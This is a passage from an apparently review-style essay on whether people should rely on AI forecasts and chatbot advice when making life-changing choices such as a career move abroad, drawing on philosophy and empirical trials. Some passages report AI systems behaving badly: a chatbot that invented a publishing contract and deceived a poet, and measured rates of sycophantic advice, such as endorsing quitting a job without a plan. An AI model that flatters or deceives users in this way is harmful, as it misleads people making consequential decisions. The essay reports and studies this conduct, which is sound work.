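Register and colleagues instead ask whether the present self can recognise the new values as a legitimate development of who she already is, or only as a break from it. The cult fails this test. They contrast it with the case of a person whose depression has not responded to treatment and who is considering a carefully controlled psychedelic session. Research has linked such sessions to greater wellbeing and a stronger sense of meaning, and those benefits may outweigh the risk of becoming alienated from her later self.

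The advantage of this over a fixed weight is that Ana can apply it to each predicted change separately. Suppose a forecast says that after five years in Lisbon she would probably care more about her pupils, care less about money, and lose interest in her friends in Leeds. She might welcome the first change, accept the second as long as she still paid into a pension, and reject the third. She couldn't make these distinctions from a single predicted score of 8. She could also ask what would make the third change less likely, such as regular visits home.

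The test still lets the present self veto changes, including improvements she can't yet appreciate. Someone prejudiced against foreigners might refuse a job abroad because she doesn't want to become fond of them. Most people would say her later self would have better values, even though her present self can't endorse them. Similarly, the nobleman's older self might say he had learned how estates work, not merely grown selfish. Deciding whether someone has learned something or been corrupted requires a judgment about which values are better, and a forecast of satisfaction doesn't include that judgment.

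Ana's endorsement may also depend on how close she feels to her later self. Register and colleagues hope that stories from a digital life model would help her empathise with her possible future selves, and they cite research suggesting that such imagining can make a future self feel closer. McCoy and Ullman report that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient, and that those who see themselves as more similar to their future selves tend to be more satisfied with life ten years later. But a vivid story could also persuade Ana to endorse a change, perhaps even joining the cult, so the test would be fairer if the system described the Ana who stayed in Leeds just as vividly.

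Psychology research offers a rough guide to which changes feel like a break from one's former self. McCoy and Ullman describe work by Chen and colleagues, who asked people which of their features caused others, and how much changing each one would disrupt their sense of self. People expected more disruption from changing a feature that caused many of their other features. If Ana's caution explains her choice of profession, her savings and her friendships, losing it would probably feel like a bigger break than losing her taste for spreadsheets. The research is about how people see themselves, so it can't establish which changes they ought to accept.

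### Choosing something other than happiness

So far, we have assumed that the selves disagree about which life would be better for Ana. They may also disagree about how much her own happiness should matter, because people want things besides happiness.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 Americans hypothetical choices between two options and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. For example, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 and allowed 6. If people chose the option they thought would make them less happy, a wrong prediction of how they would feel couldn't explain the mismatch.

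The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time, and the mismatches tended to go in the same direction. Among students at Cornell University, 23 per cent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the one with more money, while only 1 per cent did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that offered extra money, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier.

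The scenario most like Ana's asked the students to choose between following their passion and pursuing a more practical career. Here 38 per cent chose against their own prediction. Nearly all of them, 35 per cent of the total, expected to be happier following their passion but chose the practical career. By contrast, only 5 per cent chose against their prediction when the options were an apple and an orange. (These percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.)

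Predicted happiness was still the best single predictor of the students' choices. After the researchers accounted for it, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness, and social status also stood out. In the career scenario, predicted happiness alone explained 24 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this to 37 per cent.

Some of these choices may be mistakes. Other psychologists have argued that people give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as pay. Only 7 per cent of the students called their mismatches mistakes, but 23 per cent thought they would regret them. The choices were also hypothetical. When the researchers put the two questions to separate groups, the gap between choices and predictions shrank by about a third, perhaps because people who see both assume they should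 give different answers.

Benjamin, Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones later studied a real decision, the choice of a medical residency, in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). After medical school, most American graduates enter a residency, three to seven years of hospital training. They rank the programmes that interviewed them, and a central system matches them to one. The system gives them good reason to rank honestly. The team surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings. The students rated their top four programmes on how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be there, and on nine other features.

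The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with a programme's position in three rankings: the one the student submitted, one based on the student's predicted life satisfaction, and one based on their predicted happiness. A larger number means a stronger association, with the other features held constant.

| Feature | Actual choice | Predicted life satisfaction | Predicted happiness |
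|---|---|---|---|
| Life seems worthwhile | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Appeal to one's partner | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Students gave prestige about one and a half times as much weight as social life in their actual choices, but only about a quarter as much in their predictions of life satisfaction. The same was true of how much the programme appealed to their partner.

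To check whether the students were accepting a few unhappy years in return for a happier career, the researchers combined predictions of happiness during the residency, the ten years after it, the rest of the student's career and retirement. Prestige and the partner's wishes still counted for far less in this combined measure than in the students' choices. Even so, students often preferred the option with the higher predicted wellbeing. Only about 18 per cent of the students invited completed the survey, so the figures may not hold for all medical graduates.

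These results give some support to forecasting life satisfaction instead of momentary happiness. In both studies, predictions of life satisfaction matched people's choices more closely than predictions of how happy they would feel. But the results also show why Ana can't copy a predicted satisfaction score into Pettigrew's formula. The values in the formula have to cover everything each self cares about, including her family's happiness and whether her work is useful. Suppose she expects to be a little more satisfied in Leeds but moves away because she wants to teach. With a better forecast, she could know more exactly how much satisfaction she was giving up. Whether teaching was worth it would still depend on how much she cared about teaching, both now and after years of doing it.

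## Does deferring to a forecast undermine authorship of one's own life?

If a colleague in Lisbon asked Ana why she became a teacher, "A program predicted I'd be half a point happier" would be an odd answer. Many philosophers think people should author their own lives, which roughly means choosing for reasons they grasp and endorse. But it isn't obvious what Ana's reasons could be when she can't know what the new life would be like or what she would come to care about in it.

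### Choosing in order to find out

Paul answers that Ana can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who she would become, which Paul calls choosing for "revelation". Ana doesn't know what teaching in Lisbon would be worth to her, but she knows whether she wants to find out, and she can rationally go or stay on that basis. Her predicted life satisfaction doesn't affect this choice, because she isn't choosing based on how good the life will feel.

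*Choosing to be changed*, a philosophy paper that responds to Paul, considers Julia, a doctor in a small English town who may volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. On Paul's account, Julia can go because she wants to discover what the work is like and how it would change her. The paper accepts this as one reason among others but questions whether it should count for much. "I married you to find out what it would be like" would not be an acceptable reason to give a spouse. Choosing a career only out of curiosity also seems shallow, and moving abroad affects people who could reasonably expect a better explanation.

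Curiosity about who she would become also isn't a reason for Ana to choose one new life over another. She would discover a great deal about herself by teaching in Lisbon, but also by working on a fishing boat in Norway. Her curiosity could be a reason to leave Leeds without being a reason to teach.

### Acting from who one already is

*Choosing to be changed* proposes that people should base their choices mostly on their practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles they have and endorse on reflection. Julia values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go to Syria whatever the experience would be like. Similarly, someone might miss a football match to sit with a friend whose mother has died. She doesn't compare how the two evenings would feel, because keeping her friend company is part of being a good friend.

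A forecast of 7.4 doesn't cancel the reasons Ana may already have for a choice. She has a reason to teach if she has spent years helping at a homework club and cares about children who are falling behind, and a reason to stay if she has promised to help her sister through a difficult year in Leeds.

Moving may change the identity on which Ana bases her choice. The paper's reply is that she acts with integrity if her choice expresses what matters to her now, including her hopes for who she will be. But this has the same weakness as any rule that counts only present values, since a later Ana will have to live with the result. Ana may also endorse parts of her identity without much thought. For example, she may consider herself cautious because her parents said it so often that she never questioned it.

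Her identity may not settle the matter, because if she cares about both the homework club and her sister, she has good reasons on both sides.

### Two careers on a par

In the philosopher Ruth Chang's theory, two options are on a par if a person can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Villiger gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the value of pursuing truth. Suppose neither value outweighs the other, and nothing else about the two careers makes one better.

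Philosophers often use a small improvement to show that two options can leave a person torn without being equal. If a career in philosophy and an alternative were equal, raising the philosophy salary by £500 a year would make philosophy the better choice. But most people who were torn between the two careers would still be torn after the raise, so the careers were not equal.

A small difference in predicted happiness works like the £500. Suppose a perfectly accurate system predicts that the person would rate her life at 7.3 as a physician and 7.2 as a philosopher. Medicine's advantage is real but may be too small to make it the better career overall. A large difference could settle the choice, because if the prediction for philosophy were 4, the careers would probably not be on a par. A forecast can therefore show that a choice only seemed hard, but it can't settle a choice between options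 that are still on a par after the person has taken the forecast into account.

Chang thinks that people can settle such choices by creating a new reason. For example, a person might commit to medicine by putting herself behind something about it, such as being someone who takes responsibility for other people's wellbeing. Her commitment gives her a reason to become a physician that no system could have found earlier, because it didn't exist. A system might correctly predict that she will commit to medicine, but the prediction wouldn't give her the reason, just as predicting that she will make a promise doesn't oblige her to keep it.

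She could also choose medicine without committing to anything about it, which Chang calls drifting. Villiger notes that an AI system can help a drifter the way a coin toss would.

Villiger thinks AI can also help people commit, but can't commit for them. A conversation with a chatbot might lead Ana to think of a reason herself, or she might adopt one from its text. Villiger counts both as her own reasons, because she has to recognise them as reasons and endorse them. If she asks which career is better for her and simply accepts the answer, she hasn't committed. He argues this is partly because language models don't think and so produce text rather than reasons. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, since Ana's wisest friend couldn't commit for her either.

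Systems that learn people's preferences from their behaviour will usually miss parity. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it again next week, just like a person who had always preferred it. If she drifts, she may play tennis one week and football the next, like a person who doesn't mind which she plays. A system trained on such records might classify Ana as preferring teaching, or as indifferent, when she could still make either career the better one for her by committing to it. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag possible parity when the options offer different kinds of value, neither is better in every important respect, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

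Not all philosophers accept that parity exists. Some think hard choices are hard because people don't know enough about their options, in which case better forecasts would make many of these choices easy. Others attribute the difficulty to vague concepts, or to values that can't be compared at all. Ana can try the test by asking whether a £500 pay rise in Leeds would settle her choice. If it wouldn't, half a point of predicted satisfaction might not either.

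### Learning to value something

People can also come to care about something slowly, without any single moment of commitment. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. For example, a student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has something to offer that she can't yet hear. She can't fully explain why she is there, but if the class goes well, she will understand her reason better by the end.

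On this account, Ana would become the author of her new life mainly by learning what is good about teaching, and less by resigning. She could start learning this in Leeds by helping in a classroom on her days off. A forecast that she would rate her life at 8 as an experienced teacher can encourage her to start, but she would still have to do the learning herself.

Callard's account allows for some deference to a forecast. Suppose Ana moves only because the forecast favours Lisbon, then spends three years learning to teach well and comes to love it. She now has a much better answer for her colleague, and it would be strange to insist that her life still isn't her own because a forecast prompted the move.

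Personalised AI advisers could support this kind of learning, but they would need a way to determine which version of Ana to help. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an adviser with one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become. It gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between them. But people's hopes can be vague, romantic or contradictory, and they change. Ana might hope in March to become a teacher in Lisbon, then want security in October after a large bill. An adviser that keeps to her March goal may bind her to a hope she has outgrown, while one that switches to her October goal may help her give up because of one bad week.

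Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and recommends that the adviser point out the conflict and reason about it with her. An ordinary happiness forecast can't do that because it only returns a score.

### Deciding is different from predicting

Ana can answer the question "Will I move to Lisbon?" in two ways. She can make a prediction from the evidence that she has talked about leaving Leeds for seven years and never left. Or she can ask whether moving is a good idea and make up her mind.

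The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people normally know what they intend to do because they have decided to do it. Someone who had to discover her intentions by studying her own behaviour would be estranged from herself. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit. If the gambler treats his resolution only as a psychological fact and wonders whether it is strong enough to stop him gambling tonight, he is no longer treating whether he gambles as up to him.

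*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) draws a related contrast between working out what to believe and working out what to do. If Ana should believe that Paris is west of Prague, so should everyone else. Queloz argues that truths about what to do don't fit together as neatly as truths about geography, which leaves a larger role for the individual. He thinks this limits how far people can rely on AI to deliberate for them.

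These arguments seem at first to miss happiness forecasts, which don't predict what Ana will choose. They predict how she would rate her life if she moved, and she can't make herself happy just by deciding to be. But her happiness in Lisbon depends partly on what she does there. Suppose the system gives her a 60 per cent chance of keeping up her Portuguese, in which case she would rate her life at 7.9, and a 40 per cent chance of giving up, in which case she would rate it at 6.65. Her forecast for Lisbon is the average:

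$$0.6 \times 7.9 + 0.4 \times 6.65 = 7.4$$

Her forecast for Leeds is 6.9, so her forecast for Lisbon is higher if she keeps up her Portuguese and slightly lower if she doesn't. If she looks only at the 7.4, she is treating her own perseverance as something she can't control.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers people who resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, despite evidence that they may well fail. He argues that they can still reasonably believe they will succeed if success is up to them and they have good reason to do it. By that reasoning, Ana could resolve to learn Portuguese and plan on 7.9.

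This is risky advice, because many of the people who gave up had presumably resolved to carry on. Ana should take the 40 per cent seriously as a sign of how hard it will be to keep going, find out why others stopped, and pay for a year of lessons in advance. But she shouldn't treat it as a fact about herself that she can't change. Other parts of the forecast, such as rents in Lisbon, don't depend on her, and for those she can only rely on predictions.

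Register and colleagues worry that detailed forecasts could make people fatalistic by leading them to underestimate how much they can shape their response to events. Others might assert their freedom by doing the opposite of what a model predicts. That wouldn't make Ana's choice any more her own, because if she stayed in Leeds only to prove the system wrong, the forecast would still have determined what she did.

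### Drifting into a new life

Sometimes people change their lives without ever really deciding to. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, builds on a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between three ways of entering a new life:

- **Opting** means facing a choice that will change you and that you can't easily undo, aware of the life you are giving up.
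- **Converting**, as Ji uses the term, means that something pushes you into a new outlook without leaving you a real alternative.
- **Drifting** means taking a series of small steps without realising that you are committing yourself.

Chang's drifter knows that she is choosing between two careers but doesn't commit herself to either, while Ullmann-Margalit's drifter may not notice that she is choosing a career at all. How a person enters a life doesn't determine how well it goes. Ji accepts that people can be satisfied with lives they drifted into and suffer in lives they opted for.

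Ji argues that AI can make drifting and converting look like opting, or deliberately choosing. In January, Ana asks a chatbot to tidy up her CV. In February it suggests training courses, and in March it drafts an application. She has to pay a deposit in May and give notice in June. She has agreed to every step, so anyone reading the conversations would think she had chosen to become a teacher. But she never asked herself whether she wanted to give up accountancy, her flat and her Friday evenings with friends.

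Ji's main example is more extreme. A security guard in Guangdong, China, wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months it praised them, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a place in his town to sign it. Nobody came, because the chatbot had made up the whole arrangement. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

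This shows that a chatbot can change what someone hopes for in life, but it did so by deceiving him, whereas Ana drifted gradually. Ji offers a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often either happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, provides some evidence of related behaviour. It describes people who repeatedly sought an AI's approval for personal choices, including career paths, and often adopted its standards as their own.

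People also drifted into careers long before chatbots existed. Ana may have drifted into accountancy, and if she never seriously considers leaving, she will drift into staying. A forecast that compares staying with leaving could finally prompt her to choose.

Ji worries that a forecast can make the question look more settled than it is. Ana's range of 5.6 to 8.8 for Lisbon shows how uncertain her rating is, but not how her idea of a good life might change. People also differ in how much a recommendation influences them. If Ana has savings and knows several teachers, the forecast is one source of advice among many. Someone with no savings and nobody to ask may have little else to rely on, and a bad decision would harm them more.

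### The case for deferring

People often defer to others without seeming to lose authorship of their lives. Ana takes the antibiotics her doctor prescribes without studying the trials. She might leave a boyfriend on her oldest friend's advice if that friend was right about her last three boyfriends. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to improve human thinking, points out that people already turn to coaches, self-help books and financial advisers to become happier and more successful.

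A doctor only helps Ana reach a goal she already has, whereas moving to Lisbon could change her goals. That difference is important, but she would like to be reasonably happy in either city. If a system could reliably tell her where she would be happier, it would also be helping her reach a goal she already has.

People who defer to an adviser still choose which adviser to consult. In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre described a student in occupied France who came to him for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England, but his mother depended on him. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose. In Sartre's view, going to a priest instead would also have been a choice, because some priests supported the resistance and others collaborated, and the student would have known roughly what advice to expect from the one he picked.

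If this is right, Ana remains the author of her life when she consults a forecast, because she decided to consult it and to act on it. But Sartre argued that nobody can escape responsibility by asking for advice, so she can't blame the system if she is miserable in Lisbon. The comparison with the student works only if Ana knows what kind of adviser she has chosen. He could find out where a priest stood on the war, but she may not know what data the system uses or what its developers wanted it to achieve.

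She could also adopt a policy of deferring. Suppose she has twice taken a job after an exciting interview and regretted it within a year. She decides that she will follow a well-tested forecast whenever it disagrees with her, unless doing so would break a promise or harm someone. She is like a shopper who spends too much when hungry and decides to buy only what is on her list. The shopper doesn't deliberate over each item in the shop, but she has good reasons not to.

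Such a policy can even work better than giving the forecast some weight. Suppose Ana picks the option that would make her happier 55 per cent of the time, a system does so 65 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about two options, the chance that the system is right is:

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.45}{0.65 \times 0.45 + 0.35 \times 0.55} \approx 0.60$$

If Ana cared only about her happiness, she should follow the system whenever its forecast differed from hers, unless she had important information that it lacked. Overruling it because of a strong feeling would usually make her worse off. No one has shown that an existing system can beat people at choices like hers, but if one could, deferring to it wouldn't have to be lazy or thoughtless.

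The policy also gives her a reason she understands and endorses. She could tell her colleague, "I'm bad at predicting what will make me happy, the system is better at it, and I wanted to be happy." She therefore authored the decision to defer. But she still can't explain why she is a teacher and not a nurse, so she has authored less of her life than someone who could. How much this matters depends on what else is at stake. A person who rates her life at 3 and has a very reliable forecast that she would rate it at 7 elsewhere could reasonably accept some loss of authorship.

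Finally, ignoring the forecast wouldn't automatically make Ana's choice more her own. Her original 9 for Lisbon may have come from holiday photographs and a miserable winter of audits. If she acts on that number without questioning it, they have influenced her at least as much as a forecast would. This is a good argument for getting information but a weaker one for deference, because she could learn that her 9 is too high and still weigh the reasons herself.

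The comparison with friends and doctors also has limits, because it is much harder to judge the reliability, competence and intentions behind an AI system. In Leuenberger's *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, an extract from a 2024 essay, a friend suggests you go on a date with his cousin Alex. Before agreeing, you can consider whether the friend is sober, how well he knows you both, and whether he just wants to get rid of his cousin for the evening. You can also ask him why he thinks you would get on.

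A company could also use its knowledge of Ana to serve its own interests. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, acknowledges that Queloz raised this concern about personalised advisers, and replies that the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers follow it. Ana would need some assurance that the developers had done so, especially if the company also earned a commission on flats in Lisbon.

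### Should the adviser know her well?

Leuenberger's main objection would apply even to a trustworthy system. Relying on an AI to tell people who they are and what to do assumes that identity is something to discover, but she thinks, like Sartre, that people also create their identities through their choices. She accepts that AI can act as a mirror and suggest what to do, but thinks people who follow it blindly give up the freedom to create themselves, which she calls a moral failure.

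She adds that people who always use AI to find music, careers or political candidates may forget how to do it themselves. This is more plausible for music than for emigration. Ana will make only a few decisions as large as this one, so she would miss little practice by deferring once. She would miss more if she also asked the system whom to befriend, what to read and how to spend each weekend.

Leuenberger also fears that recommendations based on who people are now will keep them that way. She suggests that moving to a city that makes you unhappy could disrupt your routine and lead you to a new hobby. Few people would choose unhappiness for the sake of a hobby, but Leuenberger is right that the life that suits Ana best today may not be the one in which she would develop most.

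Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, objects to AI systems that tailor moral advice to one person. *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (Queloz, 2025) summarises the argument as saying that deciding what to do is personal, and that this is a reason to prefer general advisers. Ana's case suggests why this might be true. A general adviser could set out the usual reasons for and against leaving a secure job for a more useful one, and she would have to work out what they meant for her. A personalised adviser might work that out for her, and she could mistake its conclusion for her own. Queloz develops the argument and finds fundamental limitations in both kinds of adviser.

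Lang defends personalised advice, arguing that general remarks about a life of service wouldn't much help someone choosing between philosophy, law and botany. A personalised adviser could remind that person of her earlier commitments, show what each option would involve for her, and help her see whether she faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, while leaving the decision to her.

Earp, Register and others replied to Leuenberger in a 2026 preprint, *In favour of personalised AI moral advisors*, which proposes six design conditions. Register and colleagues cite it to support the idea that predictions can help people create themselves more knowledgeably, provided people don't have to defer to the predictions. They also cite it when recommending that a digital life model flag decision points as opportunities for self-creation. For example, Ana's forecast could mark her first year of Portuguese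 as a point where her own choices would make a large difference.

Other supporters of personalised advisers also oppose handing decisions over to them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training language models on a person's own data to help make her values explicit. It criticises earlier proposals to outsource moral deliberation entirely to machines, because people would lose chances to improve their own reasoning and the machines would ignore changes in people's values. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) similarly argues that AI advisers improve people's moral motivation by inspiring them to act well, rather than merely telling them what to do.

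Both sides therefore reject blind deference. They disagree about whether a system that knows Ana well can help her think without doing the thinking for her, which depends partly on how people respond to such advice. Their dispute is about moral advice, and a happiness forecast doesn't tell Ana what she ought to do. The dispute becomes relevant to the forecast when she starts to treat the higher score as an instruction.

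### What the arguments rule out

All of these accounts allow Ana to use the forecast as information, as long as she doesn't treat her own future conduct as already settled. The table applies them to the other three uses. Its entries are inferences, since the philosophers didn't write about these uses.

| Account | Giving the forecast weight | Deferring to it | Letting the system decide |
|---|---|---|---|
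| Choosing to discover (Paul) | Doubtful, unless it is extremely accurate | Ruled out, with the same exception | Ruled out |
| Endorsed practical identity | Allowed, since she also values her happiness | Ruled out if it conflicts with her commitments | Ruled out if it conflicts with her commitments |
| Commitment (Chang) | Allowed, but can't settle a choice on a par | Allowed if one option is better; otherwise no commitment | Allowed if one option is better; otherwise no commitment |
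| Aspiration (Callard) | Allowed | Not enough until she learns to value the life | Not enough until she learns to value the life |
| Deciding, not predicting (Moran, Marušić) | Allowed for what isn't up to her | Ruled out if it replaces making up her mind | Ruled out if it replaces making up her mind |
| Opting (Ullmann-Margalit, Ji) | Allowed | Allowed only if she faces what she is giving up | Mostly ruled out |
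| Self-creation (Leuenberger) | Allowed | Ruled out if she follows it blindly | Ruled out |

Only Paul's account casts doubt on Ana giving the forecast weight. The doubt comes from epistemic alienation, the gap between Ana and values that come from other people. Someone who rejects Paul's view that Ana must imagine the new life for herself has little reason to object to her using the forecast this way.

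Whether deferring is acceptable depends on how Ana does it. If she has checked the system's record, set limits on when she will follow it, and thought about what she would leave behind in Leeds, she isn't following it blindly or drifting. Her policy of deferring could even be part of her practical identity, if she values being someone who takes good advice. If she moves simply because the forecast is higher, something is missing from her authorship on almost every account, although on Callard's she can make up for it later.

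Letting the system decide is harder to defend, even if Ana agreed to it in advance. People already let automated services invest their savings, but they can usually move the money again, and changing funds is unlikely to change what they care about. A resignation is much harder to take back. Weeks might pass between Ana's instruction and the email to her firm. In that time her sister could fall ill or the charity could offer her a job, and Ana might not know the email had been sent until her employer received it.

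## What does AI advice do to people's decisions, and can design leave the choice with them?

Only experiments can show how people respond to a forecast, and no published experiment seems to have given people forecasts of their life satisfaction under two options and followed what they did next. Several have tested how people respond to chatbot advice on careers, health or relationships. In another, young adults talked to simulated older versions of themselves.

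### How often people ask

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). After filtering for unique users, it kept about 639,000, and in 6 per cent of those someone was asking what to do in their own life. Health made up 27 per cent of these requests and careers 26 per cent, or nearly 10,000 conversations. Some people asked whether to take a job or move halfway across the world, but Anthropic had no separate category for moves, so we can't tell how common questions about moving are. An earlier Anthropic report, quoted in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), found that people seeking interpersonal advice were often at a turning point, such as working out their next career move.

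Surveys of people give higher figures for advice-seeking than counts of conversations do, because someone may ask about a career once and about recipes every week. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 20 per cent of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. In a survey cited in Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, one in three American adults had used a chatbot for help with a career decision.

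In Anthropic's sample, 22 per cent of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but some told Claude they had come because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The transcripts can't show what people did afterwards, such as whether they took a job.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help them?

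Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked what people did after talking to GPT-4o. They asked a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults to choose health, careers or relationships as a topic. They then randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the rest to talk to it about hobbies. About 95 per cent answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

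Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. People followed career advice about 65 per cent of the time, less often than health advice. They didn't become clearly more cautious as the stakes rose. An AI grader rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and people followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time.

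The advice didn't leave people any happier than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the second survey the gap was 0.02, which could easily be chance. People who followed the advice had gained more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People ready to change something may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

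The trial is good evidence that people act on a chatbot's suggestions, but weaker evidence about whether they should. Participants reported their own behaviour, and most raised fairly minor issues. Someone who updated her CV would count as following career advice as much as someone who resigned. Three weeks is also too short to judge a new career, since Ana might still be working out her notice. The trial used a model that is now old, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies. Even so, the results show that advice can persuade people without making them happier, so a company can't prove that its forecasts are good by showing that customers act on them.

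In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial, students offered a wellbeing app called Flourish did better on positive feelings than a comparison group, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester. But they weren't using the app to make life-changing decisions. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on the online forum Reddit, but the rankings don't measure how people's lives went after taking the advice.

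### When people resist AI advice

Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on a computer's recommendations "algorithm aversion". Luettgau and colleagues saw no sign of it, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, found some initial resistance to personalised advice. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used a profile based on a long questionnaire, another's remembered earlier conversations, and a third group's did neither.

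After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest people may find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But on the first day the chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions to personalise replies may have put people off instead.

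Willingness to take the advice rose in all three groups over the five days, and the questionnaire group largely caught up with the others. People also rated the chatbot as more competent each day, though they had little time to see how its advice turned out. If Ana consulted the same system every evening for a month, she might come to trust it just because she was used to it.

In the British trial, 77.7 per cent of participants reported following GPT-4o's advice when it had their personal details, compared with 73.6 per cent when it didn't. These participants reported weeks later what they had done, whereas those in the other trial rated how willing they were to take the advice. In both trials, personalisation had a small effect compared with people's general readiness to take a chatbot's advice.

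People seem to be more selective about moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) varied how well an AI system justified its advice. Few people adopted advice that came with bad reasons, according to Akbulut and colleagues. But *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites experiments in which people considered AI systems more trustworthy than human advisers, and others in which AI subtly influenced their moral judgments. A forecast of 7.4 with no explanation would give Ana no reasoning to check for flaws.

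After five days, participants with the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory also felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Those whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this is because that chatbot seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't rule out that comfort would have fallen without one. If chatbots do cause the drop, it matters for Ana, because people who have already moved may be among her best sources.

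### Advice that flatters

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. AI researchers call excessive agreement or praise sycophancy. One of Anthropic's examples is telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Using an automated grader, the company found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations in which people sought guidance from its chatbot, Claude, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 per cent when people argued with Claude and 9 per cent when they didn't. If Ana objects to every doubt the chatbot raises about Lisbon, she can learn little from its eventual agreement.

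Flattery may also make advice more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, although a broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. People who seek approval may both draw more flattery and be more likely to follow advice, which could explain the result. Two 2026 experiments described by Akbulut and colleagues are better evidence of harm, though neither tested a decision about a career or a move. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict with someone else, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such advice reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives.

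Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations in which people push back. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, gave sycophantic relationship advice about half as often as its predecessor. The rate also fell on other topics, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

### Talking to an older self

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the stories a digital life model would produce. They recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28, each with an important decision to make in the next year and two options in mind. Most of the decisions concerned education (37 per cent), careers (26 per cent) or moving (17 per cent).

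Participants described their lives and goals and uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged each face by 30 years, cloned the voice, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write memories of a life in which the person had chosen a particular option. Participants then talked to this older self for at least seven minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned people to meet an older self who had chosen option A, one who had chosen option B, both, or both plus a third who had chosen an option C that the system generated. For someone torn between medicine and engineering, the third self might be a professor of bioengineering. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way. Everyone reported which option they were leaning towards before and after.

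| Older selves | Change measured | Share who changed | Share in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Options A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Options A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

Science News, citing the version published in conference proceedings in 2026, reports the same result for the new option (20 per cent compared with less than 3 per cent).

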